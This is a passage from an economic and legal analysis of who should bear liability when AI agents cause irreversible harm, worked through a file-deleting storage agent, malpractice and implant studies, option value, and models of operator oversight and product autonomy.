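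If the two cases always have the same outcome, the customers can expect 500,000 under either rule. The outcomes of claims about an AI agent are probably partly correlated. The case against the developer would concern training and testing, and the case against the deployer would concern permissions and recovery periods, but both would need to show that the agent caused the loss. Joint and several liability therefore probably increases what the firms expect to pay where proof is difficult, which gives them more reason to take care. However, Kornhauser and Revesz find that it discourages settlement when the outcomes are independent.

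A firm that might have to pay for another's mistakes also has a reason to choose its partners carefully. For building projects, *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety* gives the usual economic advice to prefer joint and several liability where one party can monitor and control the others, as a main contractor does with subcontractors. Where the parties act independently, proportionate liability may be better. AI supply chains fit neither description well. A deployer can test several models and pick the one that deletes most cautiously, but it cannot supervise how that model is trained. A developer can restrict how customers use the model, but it would struggle to check thousands of recovery periods.

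### What negligence requires of courts

Under negligence, both firms take their precautions in the example because the court knows what each should have done. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for deciding this, under which an injurer is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, times the loss, L. Schäfer and Schönenberger read this as a test of each additional precaution, so P is how much the precaution would reduce the probability of an accident. For the developer's training, B is 4,000 and PL is 0.5% of 1,000,000, or 5,000, so the developer is negligent if it omits the training.

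The test is harder to apply when two firms can each reduce the risk. If the training cost 6,000, it would be worthwhile only if the deployer had no recovery period. So a court cannot set the right standard for the developer without knowing what the deployer did or should have done.

If a court sets the standard of care too low, firms meet it and stop there, because further care would cost money without reducing what they owe. If it sets the standard too high, firms may still comply. Suppose a court required safeguards costing the developer 8,000 a year, including an approval gate on harmless actions that adds no protection. The developer would comply, because otherwise it would spend 4,000 on the sensible precaution and expect to pay 5,000 in damages, for a total of 9,000. If the required safeguards cost more than 9,000, it would take only the sensible precaution.

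Under negligence, courts also have to observe how much care a firm took. A recovery period is easy to verify, because a court can check whether the files were restorable on the day of the accident. The effort that went into training a model is harder to judge from outside, and a developer can point to tests that the model passed. Negligence is therefore likely to work better for the deployer's visible safeguards than for the developer's training. Strict liability has an advantage here because it rewards any precaution that reduces accidents, even one a court would never discover.

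The damages must also be large enough, although they need not be complete. If a careless firm owes the whole loss, the developer takes care as long as victims recover, on average, more than 40% of what they lose, and the deployer does so as long as they recover more than 30%. If a careless firm owes only for the preventable harm, these thresholds rise to 80% and 60%. Under strict liability, any shortfall in damages weakens the incentive to take care, which is a serious problem where victims never discover who harmed them or the law does not count their loss. Schäfer and Schönenberger mention multiplying the damages as one correction. If only half the victims sue, courts could double what each of them receives.

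### How much the agent is used

Even if courts get all of this right, negligence liability does not limit how often firms run a risky activity. Once both storage firms have taken reasonable care, they pay nothing for the remaining accidents, so they ignore them when deciding whether to offer the service, how many clients to accept and how often the agent should delete files. Schäfer and Schönenberger credit Shavell (1980) with first stating this point clearly.

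Suppose the clean-up service creates 10,000 a year in value before anyone pays for precautions or accidents, and the two firms receive all of it. They spend 7,000 on precautions and make a profit of 3,000. The customers' expected loss is 5,000, so the service causes a net loss of 2,000 a year. The firms will still offer it under negligence, but under strict liability they would also have to pay the 5,000, and would either close the service or find a safer way to provide it.

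A firm can copy an agent at little cost and run it far more often than it could employ people to do the same work. Under negligence, a thousand such services, each run with reasonable care, would cause expected losses of 5 million a year for which no firm would owe anything. Strict liability would add those losses to the price of the service, including the price the developer charges for each use of its model. But when two firms share strict liability, they can end up taking only one of the two precautions, as the example shows. When several firms control the risk, neither rule leads to both the right level of care and the right amount of use.

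### Evidence from childbirth and accidental deaths

The best evidence on how shared liability affects care comes from medicine, because American states have changed their rules at different times and hospitals record patient outcomes. *First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod 2006; journal version 2008) used birth records from 1989 to 2001. Over that period, 25 states changed laws that affected malpractice claims, mostly laws that applied to all kinds of injury. Currie and MacLeod took a 10% random sample of births in those states and compared outcomes within the same counties before and after each change, allowing for national changes from year to year and a separate trend in each state.

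One reform limited joint and several liability, so that a patient could collect the full damages only from a defendant that was at least 50% responsible. It reduced caesarean sections by about 7% and preventable complications of labour by 13%. Caps on damages instead increased caesareans by about 5%, and caps on damages for pain and suffering increased preventable complications by 6%. This last result was less robust when Currie and MacLeod excluded certain large states. Complications that doctors can rarely prevent, such as breech births, did not change, which makes it more likely that the reforms affected care rather than record-keeping. Neither reform had a measurable effect on babies' health scores at birth.

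The result for damage caps fits the model, since doctors who expect to pay less take less care. The result for joint and several liability is more surprising. Currie and MacLeod cite Landes and Posner's 1980 argument that the traditional rule is close to efficient if a defendant who pays can recover from the others. Kornhauser and Revesz found that the rule supports care under negligence. But those arguments assume that courts can tell who was careless and that recovering money from other defendants costs little. A patient may collect from a hospital for a doctor's mistake, or sue a doctor for failing to supervise a nurse. Currie and MacLeod explain their result by treating the reform as tying a doctor's liability more closely to the doctor's own conduct. Their figures fit that explanation but do not test it directly.

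Researchers disagree about whether these effects exist and how large they are. *Does Tort Law Improve the Health of Newborns, or Miscarry?* (Yang, Studdert and Subramanian, 2012) found no association between adverse birth outcomes and either insurance premiums or tort reforms, and suggests that liability may lead obstetricians to take more precautions than are worthwhile. But a study by Iizuka of hospital discharge records from 1994 to 2007, described in *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, again found that limits on joint and several liability reduced preventable complications.

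In *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) review more than 100 pieces of evidence and conclude that caps on damages for pain and suffering generally reduce the amount of treatment without making patients worse off. The finding about treatment excludes obstetrics and diagnostic tests. This suggests that much of the extra care doctors provided under the threat of lawsuits had little value. Limits on joint and several liability appear to improve the quality of some other kinds of care, but fewer studies examine them. Courtemanche and Garuccio also warn that the older studies rarely correct for a bias that can arise when states adopt a reform in different years.

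Carvell, Currie and MacLeod studied accidental deaths in the United States in a 2012 paper. They found that death rates fell when states limited joint and several liability, and argued that potential defendants had become more careful. In their model, the better rule depends on whether courts can observe each party's care and on how the parties' actions combine to cause the harm. Their evidence covers many more kinds of defendant than a study of doctors does, so it is somewhat more relevant to software firms. However, a death is hard to overlook and gives a family a strong reason to sue, whereas the owner of a deleted record may not notice the loss for months.

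These studies give some support to the idea that parties take more care when their liability depends on their own conduct. Their percentages should not be applied to AI agents, because obstetricians work to a professional standard that courts have interpreted for decades, and no comparable standard exists yet for agents. Courts would therefore make more mistakes about who was careless, which would weaken joint and several liability. But they would also make more mistakes in setting each firm's share of liability, which several liability depends on.

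Doctors' insurance premiums did not depend on their individual records, and claims seldom exceeded their cover, so Currie and MacLeod think that doctors feared the lawsuit itself. A lawsuit took up their time, and hospitals can look up every payment made on a doctor's behalf in a national database. A software firm that can settle quietly may have less to fear. Doctors also had a reason to choose caesareans when liability fell, because a caesarean pays roughly twice as much as an ordinary delivery and can take less time. Deployers have a similar temptation to let an agent proceed without approval, because this saves everyone time if nothing goes wrong.

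### Evidence from medical implants

A supplier that faces too much liability can also stop supplying. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, studied how American makers of medical implants lost suppliers this way. In the 1980s, a company called Vitek was the leading producer of artificial jaw joints, each of which contained about five cents' worth of a polymer from the chemical company DuPont. The joints began to fragment inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which could afford to pay. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the 651 lawsuits took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

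Problems with silicone breast implants led to similar lawsuits against other suppliers. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and several other large suppliers left the market. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to serve implant makers. Many of the rest required their customers to indemnify them and to prove they had enough insurance or other assets to do so.

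Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with those for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants so that safety problems with those products would not explain the result. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. It also fell relative to patenting by foreign implant makers, which had easier access to other suppliers. Patenting in polymers did not fall noticeably, because the chemical companies earned most of their money outside implants. In 1998, Congress exempted material suppliers from most of this liability if they did not help design or make the implants. Implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

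Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. This estimate leaves out any benefit from fewer failed implants, so it does not show that the liability did more harm than good. Greater liability also does not always discourage innovation. In earlier research, Viscusi and Moore found that companies with higher liability costs spent more on research, perhaps because they were developing safer products. In a previous study, Galasso and Luo found that states that reduced doctors' liability later had fewer medical-device patents.

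Galasso and Luo's more recent *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026) also finds a narrower effect. They matched lawsuits to new products from leading medical-device firms and found that both the sued firms and others in the same product category introduced fewer new products. Products in other categories were unaffected, and the firms did not patent less.

The implant case resembles the AI supply chain in some ways. A model developer sells a general-purpose input to many industries, and some of its customers are start-ups that could not pay for a serious accident. Galasso and Luo mention AI as a field where large suppliers might withdraw from the riskiest uses. But implants provided only a tiny part of DuPont's revenue, while agents are an important business for model developers, so developers have much more to lose by leaving. DuPont also had little control over the design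 of a jaw joint, whereas a developer can change how its model behaves and so reduce accidents, as well as avoid the customers who might have them.

A developer worried about lawsuits over lost records could train its model to ask before deleting, charge storage services more, require them to indemnify it, or refuse to serve them. Only the training makes the existing agent safer. Refusing to serve storage services makes their customers safer only if the services then use no agent or find a model that is at least as careful.

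## What irreversibility adds, and what damages leave out

So far, the storage example has treated a permanent deletion simply as an expensive one. The customers lose 1,000,000, and the calculations of care would be the same if the agent had caused 1,000,000 of repairable damage. But most people think permanent harm calls for extra caution. Economists and philosophers have given different reasons for this, and liability reflects them only in part.

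### Lost choices and irreplaceable things

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because nobody can get a wasted afternoon back. Permanence alone doesn't justify much caution. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but it would be odd to take special precautions against it. Sunstein finds two more useful meanings in environmental debates. To an economist, an irreversible act removes a choice that later information might have made valuable. In environmental ethics, it destroys something money cannot replace, such as a species.

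Agents can do both kinds of harm. If an agent deletes ten years of a company's sales records, the company may never miss them, but it can no longer consult them if a tax inspector asks a question later. When an agent deletes a family's only photographs of a dead parent, the family already knows what it has lost, so later information hardly matters. Sunstein claims that people do not value irreplaceable things in the way they value money, so a payment of the "right" size is still not an equivalent. He does not claim that these things are infinitely valuable, and people will pay only up to a point to protect them.

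Economists can calculate the value of keeping a choice open. Sunstein's account of irreplaceable things includes no such figure, and he acknowledges that the account is hard to turn into a rule.

### The value of deciding later

The economic theory of irreversible decisions began with two papers from 1974. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied activities whose environmental costs are uncertain. In their example, as Sunstein describes it, the authorities can preserve a redwood forest for recreation or open it to logging. They can preserve the forest this year and still log it next year, but they cannot get it back once it is logged. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a similar choice about whether to build a ring road through the forests around Paris. He showed that planners who replace every uncertain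 value with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

Averages mislead because they leave out what the planners could do after learning more. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives a worked example in which a forest turns out to be worth either 320 or 60 if its owner preserves it permanently. Waiting for one period and then clearing it for farming yields 140. An owner who commits to preservation now will receive 320 or 60. An owner who waits will receive 320 or 140, because they can clear the forest if it proves ordinary. An owner who clears the forest immediately gives up any chance of the 320. The option value is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better immediate commitment. (Environmental economists call this quasi-option value, to distinguish it from related measures.)

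Waiting has this value only if the decision-maker can learn something. A deployer that postpones deleting a file for 30 days, but asks nobody about it and tells nobody it will be deleted, will probably know no more on the last day than on the first.

Economists later disagreed about whether the result still holds when the decision is a matter of degree, such as how much of a forest to clear. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that it holds widely, with exceptions that are probably unimportant in practice. Economists do not dispute the original result for all-or-nothing choices, and deleting a folder is usually such a choice. People also seem to behave roughly as the theory recommends. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found strong laboratory support for Henry's prediction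 that someone who expects more information will make a less irreversible choice now.

### Deleting at once or checking first

Suppose the storage agent finds an old folder, and deleting it would save the deployer 500 in storage fees. There is a 1% chance that a customer still needs the data and would lose 1,000,000 if it were deleted. The deployer can pay 200 to find out for certain whether anyone needs it.

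If the agent checks first, it will delete the folder 99% of the time, for an average saving of 495, or 295 after paying for the check. Deleting at once saves 500 but causes an expected harm of 10,000, for a net loss of 9,500. Without the check, the best choice would be to keep the folder forever, which yields nothing, so the option value of finding out first is the full 295.

The deployer counts the damages it expects to pay, D, instead of the customer's loss. It is strictly liable here, so it owes D whenever it destroys data that somebody needed. Deleting at once is therefore worth 500 − 0.01D to the deployer, which exceeds 295 only if D is below 20,500.

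| Damages owed if the data were needed | Delete at once | Check first | Keep | Deployer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | −9,500 | 295 | 0 | Check |
| 50,000 | 0 | 295 | 0 | Check |
| 20,500 | 295 | 295 | 0 | Delete or check |
| 10,000 | 400 | 295 | 0 | Delete |

When damages equal the whole loss, the deployer's gains and losses match society's, so it checks before deleting. The court does not need to consider option value or add a premium for permanence. The deployer would prefer to delete at once only if damages fell below 20,500, about 2% of the harm. At damages of 10,000, deleting at once leaves the deployer 105 better off than checking would, but society as a whole 9,795 worse off.

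The 2% threshold is this low only because the check is cheap and never wrong. If a check can miss folders that people need, the level of damages also affects how accurate a check the deployer will buy. A check that misses more than about 3% of needed folders is worse for society than keeping everything, but with damages of 100,000, the deployer would still profit from one that misses up to about 30%. If the check misses 25%, the deployer gains 46 per folder on average while society loses about 2,200, even though the deployer could truthfully say that its agent always checks before deleting.

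A recovery period can sometimes replace the check. Suppose, as before, that there is a 5% chance each day that someone notices a missing file, and that restoring it costs 500. With a 90-day recovery period, deleting at once yields about 390 on average, which is better than checking. With a 30-day period, customers permanently lose about 21% of the folders they need, and deleting at once loses about 1,650 on average. These figures leave out the cost of storing the files for longer.

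### Why damages fall short of the loss

There are several reasons to expect that the damages for an agent's mistake will be smaller than the loss.

Damages sometimes leave out the main loss. If an agent erases an allergy from a patient's record and the patient dies, the family can usually claim for lost financial support. But *Dollars and Death* (Posner and Sunstein, 2005) explains that most American states award nothing for what the victim lost by dying. American regulators do count this loss when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, so courts and regulators can value the same death very differently.

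Common-law courts also often refuse to compensate pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from an injury to the claimant's person or property. One economic defence of this rule is that one person's financial loss is often another's gain. *Is Harm Ever Irreparable?* (Sidak, 2011) draws a similar distinction in patent disputes, between taking value from somebody and destroying it. The customer whom an agent removed from a gym's waiting list lost a place, but everyone behind that customer moved up. Deleted records are different, because nobody gains what their owner has lost. If courts treat the loss of records as purely financial and refuse compensation, the deployer does not pay for a real harm. Some statutes, including the EU's new product liability directive, also exclude certain kinds of loss.

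Even when the law would compensate the whole loss, victims may not discover it or be able to prove who caused it. If an agent discloses a customer's bank details, the fraud may not happen until two years later, and the customer will have trouble showing which of several leaks led to it. Permanently deleting a file may also destroy the best evidence of what it contained and what it was worth. A deployer could respond to liability by keeping fewer logs, which would make its mistakes harder to prove but no less common.

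These shortfalls compound. Suppose customers in the original storage example can legally recover 70% of their loss, but discover and prove only half of the claims they could win. A deletion that costs them 1,000,000 would then cost a careless firm 350,000 on average.

### The storage example with incomplete damages

Under the earlier negligence rule, the only careless firm pays the whole award, and two careless firms split it. With damages of 350,000, a developer that omits its training while the deployer takes care expects to pay 3,500 a year (1% of 350,000). The training costs 4,000, so the developer drops it. The deployer would also expect to pay 3,500 if it stopped delaying deletion, but the delay costs only 3,000, so the deployer keeps it. As with full damages, neither firm's decision depends on what the other does.

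| Average damages for a deletion | Developer trains | Deployer delays deletion | Yearly chance of harm | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 400,000 | Yes | Yes | 0.5% | 12,000 |
| Between 300,000 and 400,000 | No | Yes | 1% | 13,000 |
| Below 300,000 | No | No | 2% | 20,000 |

With damages of 350,000, permanent deletions happen twice as often as they would with full damages. The total cost rises by only 1,000 because the developer saves the 4,000 it would have spent on training. The customers' expected loss rises by more, from the 5,000 they bear when both firms take care to 10,000 when the developer stops taking care. They recover 3,500 of that and bear the other 6,500.

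Care falls in steps in this example because each precaution is all or nothing. A party takes a precaution only if it costs less than the liability it avoids. Checking the old folder costs the deployer about 2% of the harm it prevents, so the deployer has reason to check even if damages cover only a small part of that harm. The developer's training costs 40% of the liability it avoids under this rule, so as damages shrink, the developer drops this precaution first.

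Kornhauser and Revesz's milder rule, under which a careless firm pays only for the harm that due care would have prevented, does worse here. If neither firm takes care, they expect to pay 5,250 a year between them, or 2,625 each if they split it equally. That is less than either precaution costs, so neither would start taking care. Making a careless firm pay for the whole accident partly makes up for claims that victims never bring or cannot prove.

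### Harm that money cannot repair

Keating, in *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts*, thinks there is a more basic problem than missing claims. Tort law mainly works by repair. A court tries to put the victim in the position they would have been in without the wrong. Money can do this when a careless person breaks a walking stick, but not when someone loses a leg, and it can repair less as the harm becomes worse and more permanent. If a fire destroys a home and everything in it, the owner can buy new possessions, but these will be part of a new life and won't restore the old one.

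Keating's main example of a loss that damages leave out is death. Under the old English rule, a personal claim died with the victim. An 1846 act, widely copied by American states, let close relatives claim for the financial support they had lost. Damages still didn't cover the victim's own loss, because there was nobody left to compensate. Keating quotes an old saying among lawyers that it is cheaper to kill your victim than to maim him. He also reports that New York City juries awarded an average of just over $1 million for a wrongful death between 1984 and 1993, compared with over $3 million in the injury cases he uses for comparison. The threat of damages is therefore weaker for causing death, the harm people most want protection from, than for causing injury.

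In Keating's view, other remedies do little to fill this gap. A court can issue an injunction, an order to stop doing something, when harm is "irreparable", so the law does treat permanence as important in itself here. But nobody plans an accident, so a court could prevent one only by forbidding the whole activity, such as driving or mining. Punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, are for seriously wrongful behaviour, whereas a driver can kill someone by glancing away from the road for a second. Keating concludes that regulators should set precautions in advance. He defends American statutes that require firms to reduce certain risks as far as they can without making the activity impossible, even where the last precautions cost more than the harm they prevent.

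An economist can accept that money does not repair a death and still reject Keating's conclusion about deterrence. To take the right amount of care, a firm needs to expect large enough damages, whether or not they fully compensate the victim. Cooter's *Hand Rule Damages for Incompensable Losses* proposes calculating those damages from the precautions that reasonable people take, which uses Learned Hand's formula in reverse. If a reasonable person would pay at most 20 a year for a backup that lowers the yearly chance of losing the family photographs by half a percentage point, the damages for losing them should be 20 ÷ 0.005, or 4,000. A firm that expected to pay this amount would take the precautions that the family would have thought worthwhile, even though the family would not feel that the money had replaced the photographs.

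Viscusi and Hersch, in *Saving Lives Through Punitive Damages*, would separate compensation from deterrence. They would use punitive damages, in wrongful death cases that warrant them, to raise the total award to the value of a statistical life, which is the amount regulators use to value preventing one death. They oppose raising compensatory damages to that level because those payments serve partly as insurance for the survivors. Their proposal would change little in cases of ordinary carelessness, which are the ones that worry Keating. Some reformers would go further and award punitive damages for near misses.

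The economic reply seems right about deterrence in principle. A legislature could set damages above what compensation requires, and for lost data, the market in backups often provides a basis for estimating the amount. But most courts do not award such damages, so Keating's criticism of existing law still applies.

His moral argument for taking precautions that cost more than they save is less relevant to most of what software agents do. He argues that physical safety is especially important because a serious injury takes away a person's basic ability to act, whatever their goals, and he contrasts this with financial losses and ordinary costs. The argument is strong for an agent that edits patients' allergy records, but much weaker for one that deletes old invoices, even if the deletion is permanent.

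### When the precaution is irreversible

A precaution can also rule out later options. Sunstein stresses that every option in a decision may carry irreversible losses, since money spent on equipment often cannot be recovered. Keeping a file preserves the option of deleting it later, but if the file leaks in the meantime, nobody can make the information secret again.

*The Value of Waiting and the Incentives to Take Care* (Bieri, 2014) shows how a court could demand a precaution too early. A firm can spend $80 on a smoke scrubber that lowers the chance of an accident from 30% to 20% in each of two periods. An accident would cause $100 of harm in the first period and either $1,300 or $500, with equal probability, in the second. The firm will learn which before the second period begins.

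Once the firm knows the second-period harm, it should install the scrubber only if an accident would cost $1,300. The scrubber then prevents $130 of expected harm, compared with only $50 if an accident would cost $500. The expected total cost, including accidents, is $275 if the firm waits to find out and $280 if it installs the scrubber immediately, so waiting is slightly better.

A court could miss this by assuming that the choice is between installing the scrubber now and never installing it. Never installing it would cost $300, so $280 looks like the better figure, and the court would call the firm negligent for waiting. What happens next depends on which damages a negligent firm must pay:

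| If the court ignores the value of waiting | Firm's expected cost if it installs now | Firm's expected cost if it waits | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent firm pays only for the harm that care would have prevented | $80 | $75 | Waits |
| Negligent firm pays for all the harm | $80 | $110 | Installs now |

The court's mistake does no damage if the firm pays only for preventable harm, because what it pays for waiting then equals the extra harm that waiting causes. If the firm must pay for every accident, including those the scrubber would not have prevented, it installs the scrubber too early. Bieri shows that this need not happen when the precaution removes nearly all of the risk. If the scrubber lowered the chance of an accident from 10% to zero, the firm would wait under either rule, since there would be no unavoidable accidents to pay for.

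Courts therefore face a trade-off in deciding how much a negligent firm must pay. In the storage example, charging careless firms for all the harm helped to make up for incomplete damages. In Bieri's example, the same rule leads to wasted precautions when a court is mistaken about timing. The better rule for agents depends on whether missing claims or excessive standards are the larger problem. Missing claims seem more likely to be the larger problem when the harm falls on strangers who may never learn what happened.

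Bieri's warning applies more to some precautions than to others. A deployer can switch on an approval gate today and switch it off next month if a better model makes it unnecessary, so it loses little by acting early. A developer that retrains a model cannot recover the money if its next model needs a different method. Courts should therefore be more willing to excuse a delay in retraining than a missing approval gate, especially if the developer was using the delay to find out which method works. Bieri deliberately leaves out cases in which the accident itself destroys an option, but says that a court should count that loss too. A firm that postpones a precaution against permanent deletion keeps its own options open but puts its customers' options at risk, and those are usually worth far more.

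### What reversibility is worth to a firm

Ordinary damages depend on the size of the loss, not on whether anyone could have undone it. If one agent destroys data worth 10,000 and another scrambles data that an engineer can restore for 10,000, their deployers owe about the same. Making an action reversible reduces a firm's liability only by reducing the loss that a court will count. In the old folder example, the risk of a permanent deletion costs the deployer 10,000 under full damages, so it would pay up to that amount for a reliable way to undo the deletion. If the law counted only 20,000 of the customer's loss, the same risk would cost the deployer 200, and it would pay at most 200 to remove it.

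Courts could instead compensate people for the lost choice itself. Sunstein notes that American federal law already requires officials to consider the value of such a choice, called option value, when they assess damage to natural resources. In the old folder example, the deployer would owe 10,000 as soon as it deleted the data, whether or not the customer ever needed them. On average, this equals a 1% chance of owing 1,000,000 later. But the customer would not have to wait years for the need to arise, by which time the evidence may be gone and the deadline for a claim may have passed.

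## Economic models of AI developers and operators

In the storage example so far, both firms know what each precaution achieves, and the deployer's staff supervise the agent as carefully as the deployer wants. Neither assumption is very realistic, because customers can't see how much effort a developer put into training, and a busy operator may approve a request without reading it. Several recent economic models include these problems. Their conclusions about who should pay for an AI system's mistakes differ, mainly because the models' assumptions differ about what each party can observe and when it acts.

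### Checking by the operator and hidden spending by the developer

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model an expert, such as a doctor or an engineer, who uses an AI system to decide whether to do something risky. They call the expert the "AI operator", although this person also chooses and buys the system, as a deployer would. The developer first decides how much to spend on accuracy, which nobody outside the firm can observe, and sets a price. The operator then decides whether to buy the system, receives a recommendation, and can pay to check it before acting. When the system hallucinates, its recommendation is no better than a coin toss, and checking catches only some hallucinations.

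The figures from their numerical illustration can describe an agent that recommends deleting an old folder. Deleting it is worth 4 to the operator. There is a 30% chance that a stranger needs the data, in which case deletion costs the stranger 20 and the operator 4 in reputational damage. Without advice, the operator should keep the folder, because the expected combined loss is 30% of 24, or 7.2, which exceeds the value of deleting it. Checking a recommendation costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations.

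Suppose the system is reliable half of the time and guesses the other half. If it recommends deletion, the chance that someone needs the data falls from 30% to 12.5%. The operator's expected payoff then depends on who has to compensate the stranger:

| Who pays the stranger | Delete without checking | Delete only if a check finds no problem | Keep the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 1.00 | 1.87 | 0 |
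| Developer | 3.50 | 2.37 | 0 |

If the operator is liable, it checks before deleting the folder, which cuts the chance of harm from 12.5% to 2.5%. Checking is also the best choice for society, since a liable operator bears every cost of the decision. If the developer is liable instead, the operator deletes the folder without checking. The operator gains 3.50, but the developer expects to pay 2.50 in damages, so together they gain only 1.00.

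De Chiara and colleagues show that operator liability always gives the operator the right incentives to check the system and to take risks. Developer liability usually leads to too little checking, but an operator with a valuable reputation might check too much. They might also refuse to use the system at all, because they know they wouldn't bother to check it and fear what a mistake would do to their reputation.

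The drawback of operator liability is that the developer spends nothing on accuracy. A developer that owes no damages gains from a more accurate system only if customers pay more for it. But customers can't see how much the developer spent on accuracy, so it could save the money and charge the same price. Customers expect this and pay only for the accuracy the technology has without further investment. A liable developer invests in accuracy because accidents cost it money, but it invests too little because it ignores some of the benefit to the operator.

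Which problem matters more depends on how accurate the technology already is. The same illustration gives these total payoffs, averaged over all recommendations and after subtracting the developer's investment:

| Accuracy before the developer invests | Operator liable | Developer liable |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.12 | 0.99 |
| 65% | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 80% | 2.04 | 2.19 |

If the technology starts at 50% accuracy, a liable developer would raise this to about 63%, but the gain is worth less than the operator's checks. If it starts at 80%, a liable developer would raise accuracy to about 89%, and the checks that the operator no longer makes would have caught fewer mistakes. Developer liability becomes better at 65%, though this threshold is specific to these figures. In general, operator liability can be better only where it leads the operator to check, and developer liability is better once the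 technology is accurate enough.

Good checking by operators can also discourage developers from investing in accuracy. If operators catch 80% of hallucinations, a liable developer pays damages for only the remaining 20%, so each improvement in accuracy saves it a fifth of what it would save if operators caught none. De Chiara and colleagues find that better checking can therefore leave operators with a system that is less accurate than it should be.

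These results depend on the developer's spending being hidden. If customers could observe accuracy, they would pay more for a better system, and operator liability would lead to the right amount of both investment and checking. Hay and Spier (2005) found something similar for ordinary products. Public tests of how often models take destructive actions would therefore strengthen the case for operator liability, but today's system cards only partly provide this information.

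### Operators who stop paying attention

The operator in this model can't see how accurate the system is, but estimates its accuracy correctly and knows how well they can check the system. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) considers people who don't know their own limits. A manufacturer, the equivalent of the developer here, sells a system that handles some situations alone and hands the rest to its user. A more autonomous system needs help less often, but its user becomes less attentive and does worse when it does need help. "Sophisticated" users know this about themselves, while "naive" users don't and so ignore the harm they might cause.

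In a worked example, each intervention costs the user 40 in effort. The manufacturer can develop a low-autonomy system for 5 per user or a high-autonomy system for 25.

| System | Chance that the user must step in | Expected harm when they do | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10 | 50 |
| Low autonomy | 60% | 20 | 41 |
| High autonomy | 20% | 30 | 39 |

High autonomy is best overall, but if users pay for all the harm, the manufacturer earns more from the low-autonomy system. If the manufacturer pays for the harm and sells to everyone, it earns 1 from high autonomy and loses 1 on low autonomy, so liability gives it a reason to choose the high-autonomy system.

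But the manufacturer doesn't have to sell to everyone. Naive users will pay at most 32 for high autonomy, the value of the effort it saves them. Sophisticated users will pay 42, because they also avoid 10 of harm they would otherwise pay for. If three-quarters of users are sophisticated, the manufacturer can charge 42, sell only to them and earn 2. The naive users then go without the system, at a cost to society of 50 each. By the same arithmetic, the manufacturer could earn 5.5 if it sold low autonomy to sophisticated users at 26. Making the manufacturer liable could therefore leave the product no more autonomous than before and reduce the number of buyers.

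Obidzinski and Oytana also consider users who can make an effort to stay attentive. If all users are sophisticated, it is best for them to bear full liability. They are then more attentive, and the manufacturer still invests because a safer system sells for more. Unlike the buyers in De Chiara and colleagues' model, these buyers can see how safe the system is.

In this model, harm occurs only when a person steps in, and the system itself never makes a harmful mistake. That is why Obidzinski and Oytana count slower adoption as a drawback of manufacturer liability. An agent that deletes files can cause harm without anyone stepping in, so keeping it away from some users might prevent accidents. Their argument for limiting the manufacturer's liability is therefore weaker for such agents.

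### Operators who trust the system too much

*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models a situation closer to that of someone approving an agent's actions. The system predicts whether conditions favour a risky action. The user then makes an effort to learn information the system lacks, and stops the action if it turns out to have no benefit. In the storage case, the agent might correctly find that nobody has opened a folder for years, while only the client knows that an auditor will ask for it in March.

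Users in this model overestimate the system's accuracy. Suppose the system is right 95% of the time but a user thinks it is right 99% of the time. The user expects one mistake in 100 when there are five, so effort seems only a fifth as valuable as it is. A fully liable user therefore makes the same effort as someone who knows the true accuracy but pays only 20% of the damages. Courts would have to charge this user five times the harm to get the right amount of effort.

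Without this bias, full user liability is again best. With it, moving some liability to the manufacturer may help, but users then have less to lose and make even less effort. If users exaggerate the benefit of each improvement in accuracy, they will overpay for it, so a manufacturer with no liability will spend too much on accuracy. Sharing liability reduces that spending, and the less accurate system gives users more reason to be careful. If users underestimate the benefit of each improvement, the manufacturer spends too little, and sharing liability could make this better or worse.

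A court or legislature would need to know how users' beliefs change as the system improves, which is difficult in practice. Obidzinski and Oytana acknowledge that this relationship probably varies between products. They also point out that a negligence rule can't correct excessive spending on accuracy, since it sets only a minimum.

### How much autonomy to give a product

*Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Chen and Hua, 2024) also examines autonomy, in products such as partly self-driving cars. The maker chooses how much control to leave to the user and how much to spend on research. Both the AI and the user can cause ordinary accidents that hurt third parties. The AI may also create a small risk of harm so large that no firm could pay for it. Chen and Hua find that charging makers more than the harm from ordinary accidents can reduce excessive autonomy and make society better off, even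 if it discourages research.

A hypothetical example shows why this might work. Suppose that letting an agent do one more kind of task alone saves its maker 12, but causes expected losses of 10 from ordinary harms and 5 from rare disasters that the maker could never pay for. A maker that pays only for the ordinary losses gains 2 by allowing the task, while society loses 3. If courts charged the maker 15 for the ordinary losses, it would leave the task under human control.

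Chen and Hua find that a well-designed liability rule can lead to the right amounts of autonomy and research when the research reduces the AI's risks in general, but that no rule is fully efficient when firms can direct research at the extreme risk alone. This is probably because such research doesn't reduce ordinary accidents, so it doesn't lower the extra charge the maker pays.

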